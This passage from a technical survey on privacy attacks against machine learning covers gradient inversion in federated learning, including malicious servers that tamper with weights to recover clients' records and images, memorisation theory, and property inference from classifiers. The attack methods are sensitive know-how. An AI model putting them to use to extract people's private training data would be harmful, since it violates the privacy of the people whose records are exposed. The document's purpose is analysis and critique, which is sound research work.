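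Diana and colleagues attack tables of records over several rounds. The attacker operates the server and sets parameters that divide the space of possible records into slices. The attacker then uses the returned gradients to find which slices contain records, and subdivides those in the next round. In their test, a client used all 2,048 of its California census records for each update. The attack recovered every record within 11 rounds, or about 186 records per update on average.

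An earlier method by some of the same researchers needed 20 rounds, even when given the distance between records. After four rounds it had recovered nearly 1,000 true records, mixed with about 430 false ones. False census records are generally harder for a person to spot than false photographs because they look much like true ones. The newer attack therefore compares consecutive rounds to certify when a slice holds a single record. Under the paper's assumptions, this test is right with probability 1, though rounding errors prevented complete recovery on HARUS.

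The attack needs 11 rounds, so it cannot be used against a phone that takes part only once. The requirement is less of an obstacle when the clients are hospitals or banks, which tend to stay available throughout training.

In image networks, the fully connected layers come late, so the ratio gives features instead of pixels. *ARES* addresses both this problem and the mixing of examples. The server's operator sets the parameters so that the network's own fully connected layer separates the examples and the convolutional layers before it preserve enough of each image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, and in most images a small share of the patterns accounts for nearly everything. The attacker therefore looks for an image that needs few patterns and would produce the recovered features, which greatly reduces the number of unknowns.

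On a four-layer convolutional network, the reconstructed ImageNet images had an average quality of 104.9 decibels at a batch size of 32, which makes them practically perfect copies. At a batch size of 256, the average was 41.6 decibels, so a typical pixel was off by less than 1% of the full range. The best passive attack in the comparison reached about 19 decibels at batch sizes of 32 and 64 and produced nothing recognizable at 256. However, the network was small, and the paper gives the size of an ImageNet input as 14,784 numbers, about a tenth as many as in the usual 224 × 224 color image.

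All of these attacks assume that clients train on whatever parameters they receive. Guo and colleagues consider active attacks impractical because a client could inspect the model and refuse it. Their argument is strongest against attacks that insert an extra layer. ARES keeps the agreed architecture and changes only the weights, which clients expect to change in every round. But some of those weights pass their input through unchanged, a pattern that ordinary training would be unlikely to produce, so whether the attack works in practice depends on whether clients inspect the weights.

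### Adapters and text

Clients that fine-tune with LoRA send gradients for only the adapter's two thin matrices, so the server has far fewer numbers to match. Guo and colleagues' attack on such updates succeeded on small images but failed on ImageNet. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) studied adapters on a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The network adds to each patch a positional embedding, a list of numbers that marks the patch's place in the image. LoRA normally freezes these embeddings, so the client sends no gradient for them, and the patches in reconstructed images come out jumbled.

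In the attack by Badiya and colleagues, the server has clients use a model with an extra trainable positional embedding in its layers. The server's operator then searches for the client's image among those a pretrained image generator can produce. For single CIFAR-10 images, the added embeddings raised reconstruction quality from 15.8 to 25.9 decibels, which reduced the typical pixel error from about a sixth of the full range to a twentieth. For 128 × 128-pixel faces, quality rose from 11.7 to 19.5 decibels. CIFAR-10 images still reached 21.0 decibels at a batch size of four, but the gains were smaller at 16 and 32.

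The researchers call this server passive because it discloses the architecture in advance and never tampers with the weights. The term understates the server's role, since its design choice increases the leak. But they report that the extra embeddings also improve the model, so clients might have good reason to accept them.

The generator raises the population baseline again, since it can already generate realistic faces and fill in plausible details that the gradient never contained. But the comparison here uses the same generator with and without the embeddings, so the generator alone can't explain the 10-decibel difference.

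Badiya and colleagues say that other attacks on federated adapters, including PEFTLeak and MineGRAD, rely on maliciously modified weights. DAGER, an attack on text, uses the rank of the gradient in a language model's attention layers. Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can test which tokens are consistent with the gradient, whereas an image attack has to search a continuous range of colors. With LoRA, however, Badiya and colleagues say DAGER works only if the number of tokens does not exceed the adapter's rank, which limits it to about one short sentence at a rank of 16.

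### Several local steps

The figures so far are mostly for clients that compute one gradient and send it. In FedAvg, clients take several training steps before sending an update, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave that case to future work.

Diana and colleagues tested their active attack on a client with 1,024 census records and batches of 128, allowing 30 rounds. The attack recovered 560 records when the client made one pass over its data (eight steps) per round, and about 259 when it made five. The slices shift as the parameters change, so a record can move from one slice to another while the client trains. Larger batches mean fewer steps per pass, and with batches of 512 and two passes per round, the attack recovered 863 records. There were fairly few false recoveries in most settings, but the learning rate was only 0.0001, which kept the parameters from moving far.

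ARES estimates the gradient at each step of a client's training by assuming that every step changed the model's parameters by the same amount. On skin-lesion images in batches of eight, its reconstructions had about twice the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels, of those from an earlier active attack on a convolutional network.

Badiya and colleagues' results for FedAvg are much weaker, and with 16 images per client, the large advantage seen for single gradients disappeared. The added embeddings improved the generator-based attack from about 11 decibels to between 13.1 and 13.6, which still leaves a typical pixel off by more than a fifth of the full range. Two attacks without the generator scored between 13 and 14 decibels with or without the embeddings.

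### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server read only the sum of the clients' updates. Under FedSGD, every client starts from the same parameters, so the sum is the gradient of one larger batch. Ten clients with 30 ImageNet images each would give the server the gradient of a batch of 300. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's passive attack recovered 12% of a batch that size, compared with almost all of a batch of 64. The server's operator would also not know which client a recovered image came from. Against a passive server, secure aggregation works by making the batch larger, so it gives less protection when few clients take part or each has little data.

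An active server can get around secure aggregation by sending different parameters to different clients. An earlier attack, LOKI, chooses these parameters so that each client's data affects a separate part of the gradient, and the parts stay separate when the protocol adds the updates together. ARES combined this approach with its own method for ten clients. The reconstructed images had an average quality of 53.7 decibels for 320 images in total and 51.9 for 640, so adding the updates together protected the images very little. The attack would fail if the clients could confirm that they had all received the same model.

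### Failures on realistic image networks

Passive attacks on ordinary image networks have been much less successful, and Guo and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why. It bounds the reconstruction error of gradient matching by an expression that includes the square root of the batch size times the number of values in an image, so going from one image to 64 multiplies that part by eight. The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual error could be much smaller and need not grow at that rate, although Guo and colleagues treat the theorem as proof that it does. The theorem also assumes that the search has a single well-behaved minimum, while gradient matching generally has many. Their experiments are better evidence that large batches and large images make the attack harder.

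Attacks can also recover less when the attacker lacks information about the batch. Bouros and Liavas tried to recover the features entering the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction. At a batch size of 128, one version of their attack scored 0.98 when they supplied the labels and 0.68 when they did not. An older attack that does not use labels scored 0.93. Not knowing the batch size mattered less. Guessing too high often improved the results, because the search had spare places for images it would otherwise have missed, while guessing too low made them worse.

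Clients often send back running averages of their private batches' means and variances along with the gradient, so these statistics may be easier to obtain than Huang and colleagues' 2021 criticism suggested. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, observe that by default such an average is 90% the value the server sent and 10% the value from the client's batch. If the server sent a mean of 2.0 and received 2.3, the batch's mean was (2.3 − 0.9 × 2.0) / 0.1 = 5.0. A passive server's operator can therefore calculate the exact statistics after a single step, unless the client withholds the averages.

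Even with this advantage and all the labels, Valadi and colleagues mostly failed to recover images. They tested six families of modern image classifiers and three object detectors. On ImageNet, images were harder to recover from networks closer to those that companies deploy. All three detectors resisted the attack when clients normalized with their own batch's statistics, as is usual in training, but YOLOv8-nano became vulnerable when clients used fixed statistics. They concluded that reconstruction "appears improbable" for modern, well-tuned image networks with a passive server, even from a batch of one.

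A search can fail even when the information is present, as the early failures of gradient matching on deeper networks demonstrated. Valadi and colleagues therefore added a test that requires the true image. They moved in small steps from a random starting image to the true one, and checked at each step whether the attack's objective favored that direction over random ones. If it does not, the objective cannot guide a search toward the true image. For YOLOv8-nano, the test found a signal, but the objective changed by only about one part in ten billion along the whole path, so an attack running at ordinary numerical precision fails.

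Recovery also depends on the stage of training. *Inverting Gradients* recovered recognizable photographs from a trained network, but *CENSOR* (2025), which reimplemented five attacks, reports that most of the threat occurs in the first few passes through the data. Clients that join early with only one or a few examples would therefore be most at risk.

These failures are compatible with the earlier successes because the conditions differed. The exact passive recoveries used random weights and a fully connected first layer, and their method does not need a search. Valadi and colleagues tested gradient matching on networks that begin with convolutions or patches, and they excluded active servers and attackers with a trained model of what the images look like. They acknowledge that the second exclusion matters and cite GradViT, which used statistics from another trained network to reconstruct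 224 × 224 images from a vision transformer's gradients.

The difference has already affected a decision in Sweden, where two healthcare providers ran a pilot that used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to the hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that someone might be able to reconstruct patients' data from the shared weights, and the providers did not extend the project. Valadi and colleagues present this as an example of how uncertainty about the risk can stop useful work. However, they say it remains open whether their findings for images apply to tables of patient records, which the pilot used. Models for tables often begin with a fully connected layer. Diana and colleagues recovered all 2,048 census records from a model with this design, but only by controlling the server.

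## Why do trained weights keep information about individual examples?

A finished model contains no gradients, but training produced its weights by adding gradients up. With plain gradient descent over T steps,

final weights = starting weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

where each g is the gradient of one batch. An attacker who has only the final weights cannot simply apply gradient inversion to this sum, because it runs over thousands or millions of batches and training computed each gradient at different weights.

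Some examples nevertheless leave a recognizable trace. Suppose the clinic gives its model a third weight, v, which applies only to patients with a certain rare disease:

f(x, r) = wx + b + vr

r is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for everyone else. The slopes for w and b differ from patient to patient, but over thousands of patients these deviations mostly cancel, leaving the shared trend. The slope for v is (prediction − y) × r, which is zero for everyone without the disease. If only one patient has the disease, training changes v only when that patient is in the batch, and keeps changing it until the model predicts that patient's stay correctly.

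Suppose the other patients bring w to 1.5 and b to 0.5, and the patient with the disease had two earlier admissions and stayed 12 days. The shared weights predict 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 3.5 days for this patient, so training brings v to 8.5 to make up the difference. Anyone who has the weights and knows about the two admissions can work out the 12 days. Without this patient, v would have stayed at its starting value, whereas leaving out any one of the others would hardly change w or b.

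No single weight in a neural network belongs to one patient in this way, but an unusual example activates combinations of neurons that few others activate, so its gradients account for much of the change along those combinations. A typical example leaves less information in the weights, also because the model has already learned to predict it from similar examples, and its gradient shrinks with the model's error. *When is Memorization Necessary for Machine Learning?* (2025), a university lecture, lists a membership test that checks for this trace by comparing a record's gradient with the direction in which the trained weights differ from the weights that would be best for the whole population.

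### Label memorisation and the long tail

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned the comparison between training with and without an example into a definition. For an example with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, the amount of label memorisation is

Pr[a model trained with the example predicts yᵢ] − Pr[a model trained without it predicts yᵢ]

The probabilities come from the randomness of training, such as the random starting weights. If 95% of networks trained with a blurry photograph of a bee label it correctly, but only 15% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.8.

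Deep networks typically fit 95 to 100% of their training labels, and on ImageNet they can fit over 90% even when the labels are completely random. Textbooks advise against memorising labels, since fitting a mislabeled or highly unusual example should not help with new ones. Feldman asked whether memorising labels is a flaw of current methods or necessary for accurate learning.

His answer rests on the fact that most categories are mixtures of many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, cover many species, angles and backgrounds. A few combinations are common, but many are rare, and the rare ones form the long tail of the distribution.

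Suppose half of all data comes from 500 uncommon subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and the other half comes from 500,000 very rare ones, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. In a training set of 1,000 examples, about 184 of the uncommon subpopulations and about 500 of the very rare ones will typically appear exactly once. Memorising the label of an uncommon one is useful because about 1 in 1,000 new cases will come from the same subpopulation. Doing the same for a very rare one has almost no benefit, but a learner with a single example of each cannot tell them apart. If the labels are yes or no and the learner would otherwise have to guess, memorising all 684 labels lowers its error by about 9 percentage points, almost all of it from the 184 uncommon examples.

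Feldman's theorem gives the general cost. Calling an example a singleton if it is the only one from its subpopulation,

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared once. In the example above, τ₁ is about 0.00027. Feldman also worked out the cost for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 examples and ten classes, about 17% of the examples are singletons. A learner that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15%. The same reasoning extends to labels that may be wrong, as long as a singleton's given label is more likely to be right than any other.

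The proof needs three assumptions. First, the learner must be unable to predict a singleton's label from the rest of the data. Second, subpopulations with a frequency of around 1 in n, where n is the number of training examples, must make up a good share of the data. If every singleton came from a far rarer subpopulation, a model could ignore them all and lose almost no accuracy. Third, a model's prediction for one example must be tied to its predictions for the rest of that example's subpopulation. Feldman needs this assumption for inputs such as photographs, which never recur exactly. Without it, he acknowledges, one could alter any such model to give wrong answers on exactly its training photographs without affecting its accuracy on new ones. The assumption is plausible for neural networks, which tend to treat similar inputs alike, but he proves it only for simpler methods.

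Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* that existing work groups valid but unusual examples with noise and errors. In Feldman's model, the learner must treat both kinds alike because it cannot tell them apart from a single example. The objection is stronger when more information is available, for instance when a second person can check the labels of unusual examples.

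Differentially private training offers some indirect evidence, since it limits how much the model can depend on any one label. Feldman cites results where it reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on more varied photographs of house numbers. The examples that private models get wrong tend to be atypical or outliers. But private training also adds noise to what the model learns from the other examples, so reduced memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

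### Measurements on image classifiers

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory directly in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on subsets of ImageNet. For each image, they compared the networks trained on it with those trained without it. This avoided the millions of training runs needed to retrain a network many times without each of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images.

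About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them from the training set reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random reduced it by 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed somewhat more to test accuracy than average, although they included outliers and mislabelled pictures.

The theory also predicts that single training images matter for particular test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images in which the network had memorised the training image and including it in training raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100. Most of the test images in these pairs depended on only one training image. When they removed the training images in the CIFAR-100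 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, accuracy on the 888 matching test images fell from 72% to 45%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.5 points, and those 888 images accounted for almost all of the drop.

Part of this effect comes from how people assembled the data sets. The pairs with the strongest influence, above 40 percentage points, were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which a properly built test set would not contain. But over 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of these were different photographs of visually similar things, as the theory predicts.

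Feldman and Zhang also checked where in the network memorisation happens. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer on random subsets. Only 38 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen layers had already placed the unusual images close to others of their class, so the last layer had little left to memorise. Inspecting or resetting only the last layer would therefore miss most of what the network holds about individual images.

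### Tasks that require storing irrelevant details

A memorised label is a small piece of information, and a network could store it without storing the photograph. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, asked when a learner must keep the rest of the example as well. Suppose there are n training examples of d bits each. They proved that for certain tasks, any learner whose error is within a small constant of the best possible must satisfy

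I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

The left side is the number of bits that the model M reveals about the training data X beyond what the true distribution P reveals. The right side means at least some fixed fraction of nd, the size of the whole data set.

One task is an abstraction of image labeling. Each cluster fixes the values of a few positions in a string of d bits, and the remaining positions are random. The learner must identify a new string's cluster. With d = 10,000 and 400 fixed positions, two strings from the same cluster agree on the fixed positions and about half of the rest, or about 5,200 in all. Unrelated strings agree on about 5,000, give or take 50, so the difference is easy to detect. But a learner with only one example of a cluster does not know which positions are fixed. If it stores only 500 randomly chosen positions, it must distinguish about 260 agreements from about 250, give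 or take 11, which it cannot do reliably. It therefore has to store far more of the string, although 96% of the positions are irrelevant to the cluster.

The other task stands in for language modeling. Each subpopulation has a hidden string of d bits. A training example contains a subpopulation's name and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point and with some bits flipped, and the learner has to predict the next bit. The learner cannot determine where the next test will cut the string or which bits in its copy are errors, so it has to keep every bit. For this task, Brown and colleagues proved the stronger result that as a learner approaches the best possible accuracy, its model must contain nearly everything about a constant fraction of the examples.

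The theorem covers every learning method, including neural networks, but only on tasks built like these. It assumes that the subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language and images. When there are as many examples as equally common subpopulations, about 37% of the subpopulations appear exactly once. With enough additional data, none do, and the bound weakens. An ordinary network may also fall short of near-optimal accuracy, and the theorem then doesn't apply to it.

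The theorem also does not show that anyone could extract the information efficiently. Brown and colleagues tested extraction separately on small classifiers trained on synthetic cluster data. They searched for inputs that a classifier assigned to a chosen class with high probability, and recovered on average over 97% of the bits of the singletons. These were artificial strings designed to require memorisation, so the figure does not apply to photographs or text.

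Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, extended the result to clusters with several examples and to continuous data. Their argument begins with how little two members of a cluster have in common. Anything the model knows about a new member comes from the training examples, and much of it is lost on the way:

I(M; new example) ≤ ρ × I(M; training examples)

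If ρ is 1/10,000, then 10,000 bits of information about the training examples provide at most one bit about a new example. Classifying the new example accurately takes some minimum amount of information about it, so the model must hold about 1/ρ times that amount about the training data. Feldman and colleagues then subtract the information that describes the cluster itself.

For Gaussian (bell-curve) clusters, the required memorisation is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so five examples reduce it to about a fifth. In Brown and colleagues' cluster task, each additional example reduces it to about a quarter of its previous level, because a position where two examples differ cannot be one of the fixed ones. These bounds support the view that a record is most exposed when the data contain few others like it.

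### How many bits a parameter holds

Morris and colleagues used their measure of memorisation, the number of bits a model holds about a text beyond general knowledge, to find how much a real network can store. To avoid relying on an approximate reference model, they trained on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. The sequences are unrelated, so there are no general patterns to learn. Each token takes 11 bits to describe, so each sequence takes 704. If a trained model assigned every correct token a probability of one half, describing the sequence using the model's predictions would take only 64 bits, so the model would have memorised the other 640.

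"How much do language models memorize?" estimates this capacity by training networks with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on increasingly large sets of sequences. The total number of bits the networks memorised rose with the size of the data set, then leveled off at a limit proportional to the number of parameters, about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so most of the additional precision did not store data.

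At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. For a training set of 15 trillion tokens, this is roughly 0.002 bits per token. This assumes the rate holds for a model 400 times the size of the largest one in the capacity experiment.

A model with this average can still store some passages in full. Suppose storing a 1,000-token passage takes 3 bits per token beyond general knowledge of the language. A million such passages would need 3 billion bits, about a tenth of the model's capacity, but would make up less than 0.01% of the training text. The model could store all of them and almost nothing specific about the rest of the text.

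Training stores more information about repeated passages, because each repetition contributes the same kind of gradient. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, planted random eight-digit identifiers, each worth 26.4 bits, in an adapter's training data and trained on that data for three passes. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits if it appeared four times and 23.8 bits if it appeared 16 times. A later section covers how often real models reproduce whole passages.

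### Why the estimates differ

Two studies from 2026 used random data in the same way and got lower figures. Tan and colleagues measured adapters instead of whole models. Song and Ye (2026) estimated capacity as part of *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, a study of how small networks learn arithmetic.

| Study | What training changed | What the model had to store | Bits per trainable parameter |
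|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Whole model, from scratch | Every token of random sequences | 3.5–3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Whole model, fine-tuned | Every token of random sequences | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | LoRA adapter on a small frozen model | Every token of random sequences | 2.0–3.4 |
| Song and Ye | Whole model, from scratch | One random label for each four-token input | 0.785 |

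Song and Ye's networks had only about 5,500 to 20,700 parameters. They trained with strong weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network. Both discourage memorisation. Their score also excluded knowledge of the four input tokens and subtracted points for confident wrong answers. They did not test which of these differences lowered the figure. The figure measures what their training procedure stored in small networks, so it does not refute the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. Even at 0.785 bits, the model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 0.8 gigabytes.

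Tan and colleagues reproduced the earlier figure when they fine-tuned a whole model, so their lower figures for adapters probably reflect a real difference. An adapter can affect the output only through the frozen network around it. How much it stores also depends on which layers it is attached to. With about 37,000 trainable parameters in each case, adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while adapters on the attention layers, which combine information across tokens, stored 2.03. All these figures are lower bounds because the totals were still rising slowly when training ended.

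Adapters can store less information than full models, but they usually train on far less data. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters can store at least 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. If the fine-tuning data were a million tokens long, that would be 80 bits per token. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so the adapter would have room for the entire data set several times over.

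How much of its capacity an adapter uses depends on what its gradients contain. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter in two ways on data with planted secrets. In supervised fine-tuning, where every training example includes the correct answer, the adapter stored 92% of the bits of two-digit secrets and 60% of those of eight-digit ones. In reinforcement learning, where the model produced its own answers and received only a reward for correct ones, the adapter stored none, because the model almost never guessed a secret and so hardly any gradients contained one. Reinforcement learning did store some information about ordinary arithmetic examples, whose answers the model often produced itself.

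### Memorisation in models that generalize well

A model that does well on new data can still have memorised some of its training data, although people often infer otherwise because they treat memorisation and overfitting as the same thing. Under Feldman's definition, label memorisation, averaged over examples and possible training sets, equals the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. A classifier with no gap has therefore memorised no labels on average, but even a classifier with the best test accuracy anyone has achieved can have a large gap. If it gets every training example right and 76% of new ones, its average memorisation score is 0.24.

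A small gap also gives any one person little reassurance. If a model fully memorises the labels of 1% of its examples and none of the others, the gap is one percentage point. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the adapter's main task was to read a personnel record and answer a question about it. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered every question about unseen records correctly, but it had also stored most of the secrets, which no measure of performance on new records would have revealed.

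*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, a newsletter article, explains how a model can both memorise and generalise. In benign overfitting, the model learns the general pattern and also fits the exceptions, but each exception distorts predictions only for similar inputs. The clinic's weight v is an extreme case because it has no effect on the predicted stays of patients without the rare disease, so those predictions don't reveal what v contains. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

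Memorisation can also do harm. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues) studies networks that learn a misleading shortcut and memorise the cases where it fails. Suppose that most X-rays of sick patients in a training set come from one scanner. A network could learn to recognise the scanner and memorise the few patients who don't fit the rule. Its training loss would then be close to zero, so further training would do almost nothing to teach it what the disease looks like.

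The objection is strongest for an average passage in a very large training set. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, memorisation rose until the data exceeded the models' capacity. The models then memorised less and learned more patterns that also helped with new text. With enough data, they completed passages from the training set about as often as passages outside it, so generalisation could explain all the successes. But the researchers had carefully removed duplicates beforehand, and repeated passages are the ones a model is most likely to store whole.

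## How did the 2013 study "Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones" read a training set's properties from a classifier?

Even if a model has memorised no single record, its parameters depend on what its training records have in common. Suppose that each earlier admission adds more days to an elderly patient's stay than to a younger patient's. A model trained at a clinic with mostly elderly patients might then have w = 1.5, and one trained at a clinic with patients of all ages might have w = 1.1. Anyone who knows this and sees a model with w = 1.47 can infer that its training data came mostly from elderly patients, even though the model has no input for age.

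Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) developed this kind of inference into a general method in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, credit them as the first to identify the threat. The 2013 paper appeared in the *International Journal of Security and Networks* in 2015.

Makers of speech recognition software largely use the same well-known algorithms, so a product that works better than its rivals may well do so because of its training data. Ateniese and colleagues asked whether selling such a product gives competitors useful hints about that data. They stated that they were not studying privacy leaks and did not care about protecting individual training examples. Recordings of common words may contain nothing private, but the choice of speakers could still be a trade secret. Domingo-Ferrer uses an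 example from their paper to illustrate his view that property inference hardly threatens individuals, and that view is compatible with what they set out to show.

### Training a classifier on other classifiers

The attacker has the complete trained classifier and knows which algorithm produced it, but had no influence on its training. Ateniese and colleagues considered this realistic because vendors sometimes advertise their algorithms, and a customer can take apart software that runs on their own machine. The attacker also needs data from which to build training sets with and without the property of interest. The attack then has five steps:

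1. Build a number of data sets, about half with the property and half without it, and label each one accordingly.
2. Train a classifier on each data set, using the same algorithm as the target.
3. Turn each classifier into one or more lists of numbers, called feature vectors, and give each vector its data set's label.
4. Train another classifier, the meta-classifier, to predict these labels from the feature vectors.
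5. Turn the target into feature vectors in the same way and apply the meta-classifier to them.

The classifiers in step 2 are reference models. In the clinic example, each would give one feature vector, (w, b), and the meta-classifier might learn the rule "mostly elderly if w is above 1.3". Ateniese and colleagues used a decision tree, which arranges many such threshold rules in a sequence.

The property can be any fact about the training set that affects the classifier's parameters, even if it isn't a field in the data, much as sunglasses affected the updates of Melis and colleagues' gender classifier. But the attacker has to think of the property beforehand, and has to build new data sets and train new reference models to test another one. Ateniese and colleagues describe searching through many properties as a kind of brute-force attack.

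### Accents in a speech recognizer

The first target was a speech recognizer based on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of hidden states. Here, each state is part of a phoneme (a basic sound of a language) and produces measurable sound features with certain probabilities. Training fits a bell curve, with a mean and a variance, to each feature.

Ateniese and colleagues took 11,137 recordings from VoxForge, an open speech collection that lists each speaker's gender, age range and dialect. They had no legal permission to attack a commercial product, so they used VoxForge's recognition engine, which resembled the ones that vendors sold. They tried to infer whether the recognizer had been trained only on speakers of Indian English, although dialect was not one of its inputs.

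The researchers represented each phoneme in each recognizer with one row containing the phoneme's name, 25 means and 25 variances. They chose these numbers because the training software first sets them from an average over all the recordings and then refines them. Each row could therefore retain a trace of the speakers as a group, regardless of which phoneme it described.

The meta-classifier learned from 5,420 rows, half of them from recognizers trained on Indian speakers. The researchers then tested it on 1,016 rows:

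| Source of the row | Labeled Indian | Labeled not Indian |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizer trained on Indian speakers | 220 | 22 |
| Recognizer trained on other speakers | 72 | 702 |

The meta-classifier labeled 922 rows correctly, or 91%. Always answering "not Indian" would have been right for 774 rows, or 76%, so by Salem and colleagues' formula the attacker's advantage is 0.61. The meta-classifier recognized 91% of the rows from Indian speakers and 91% of the rows from other speakers, so the uneven mix does not explain its success. But because rows from other speakers were three times as common, only 75% of its "Indian" labels were right.

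The tree was very large, with more than 800 nodes. One of its most informative numbers was the second of the 25 variances, whose typical values differed clearly between the two kinds of recognizer.

To improve on this, Ateniese and colleagues looked for the phonemes that accent affects most. They trained 100 recognizers without Indian speakers and one with only Indian speakers, then compared their bell curves using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For two bell curves with the same variance, the divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance. They kept the five phonemes with the highest divergence and trained a new meta-classifier on only the rows for those phonemes.

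The new tree had 21 nodes and labeled 306 of 314 rows correctly, or 97%. The paper's counts and its precision figures seem to have the two classes swapped, but this does not affect the total. The gain in accuracy is harder to judge because the mix of rows also changed, from about a quarter Indian in the first test to roughly half in the second. The tree's much smaller size is better evidence that the accent left a simple and consistent trace in a few phonemes.

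### Google traffic in a network classifier

The second target was a support vector machine, or SVM. An SVM separates two classes with a boundary that leaves the widest possible margin on both sides. The training examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, determine where it lies.

Suppose a clinic trains an SVM to predict short or long stays from the number of earlier admissions. Patients with one, two and three admissions had short stays, and patients with seven and nine had long ones. The boundary falls at five, halfway between three and seven, and the other three patients have no effect on it. The SVM computes 0.5x − 2.5, which is −1 at x = 3 and +1 at x = 7, so anyone with the model can work out that the clinic had a patient with three admissions and another with seven. When the boundary is curved, as it was in this experiment, the model normally stores the training examples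 that determine it, called support vectors, because it predicts by comparing new inputs with them.

The SVMs distinguished web traffic from DNS traffic, the requests that look up websites' addresses. The data came from a national network operator's records of connections, called flows, including their duration and the number of bytes sent. The researchers removed the source and destination addresses, so no field directly identified a flow as going to Google.

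The researchers selected 20,000 flows that were not in the original classifier's training data and built 70 data sets. In 35, all the web traffic went to Google's search engine, and in the other 35 none of it did. All 70 also contained general DNS traffic. They trained an SVM on each data set and pooled all the support vectors, giving each one the label of the SVM it came from.

The paper reports a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.93 for Google. Precision is the share of "Google" labels that were right, and recall is the true positive rate. The paper's own counts, 5,098 correct out of 5,291, give a slightly higher figure of about 0.96 for both. Either pair of figures is far above the 54% accuracy of always answering "not Google".

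### What the accuracy figures measure

An attacker wants to know about one classifier, but these figures are for individual phonemes and support vectors. The paper gives no rule for combining the labels of a target's rows into one answer, and it doesn't report how many whole classifiers the meta-classifier got right. A majority vote could be more accurate than any single row. If three rows were each right 91% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But all the phonemes in a recognizer come from the same recordings, so their errors may well coincide.

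A more serious weakness of the traffic test is that it may have tested the meta-classifier on SVMs it had partly seen in training. Ateniese and colleagues used cross-validation, which divides the data into parts, or folds, and tests the meta-classifier on each fold after training it on the others. They divided the pooled support vectors, and the paper does not mention keeping each SVM's vectors together. An average SVM contributed about 76 vectors, so with ten randomly chosen folds, each fold would typically contain seven or eight of them. The meta-classifier could then succeed by recognizing a particular data set instead of learning what Google traffic looks like in general. If the 70 data sets overlapped, the same flow could even appear in both the training and test folds. Ateniese and colleagues could have avoided both problems by holding out all the vectors of some SVMs and training those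 SVMs on flows that the others did not use.

The DNS traffic gives some reason for concern. An SVM's boundary depends on support vectors from both classes, so some of the 5,291 rows must be DNS flows. A DNS flow should reveal little about whether the web traffic in the same data set went to Google, yet the meta-classifier classified over 96% of all rows correctly. Perhaps very few support vectors were DNS flows, or perhaps the meta-classifier did recognize individual data sets. Separate results for web and DNS rows would have helped distinguish these explanations.

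The speech test may have a similar problem, because the paper does not explain how the researchers separated the test rows from the training rows. Later work suggests that such details can greatly affect an attack's measured accuracy. In *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks*, Suri and Evans (2021) reproduced a neural-network version of the attack that had been 97% accurate at distinguishing training sets with 38% women from sets with 65% women. Its accuracy fell to 62% when they ensured that the attacker and victim shared no data and matched the data sets' size and label balance.

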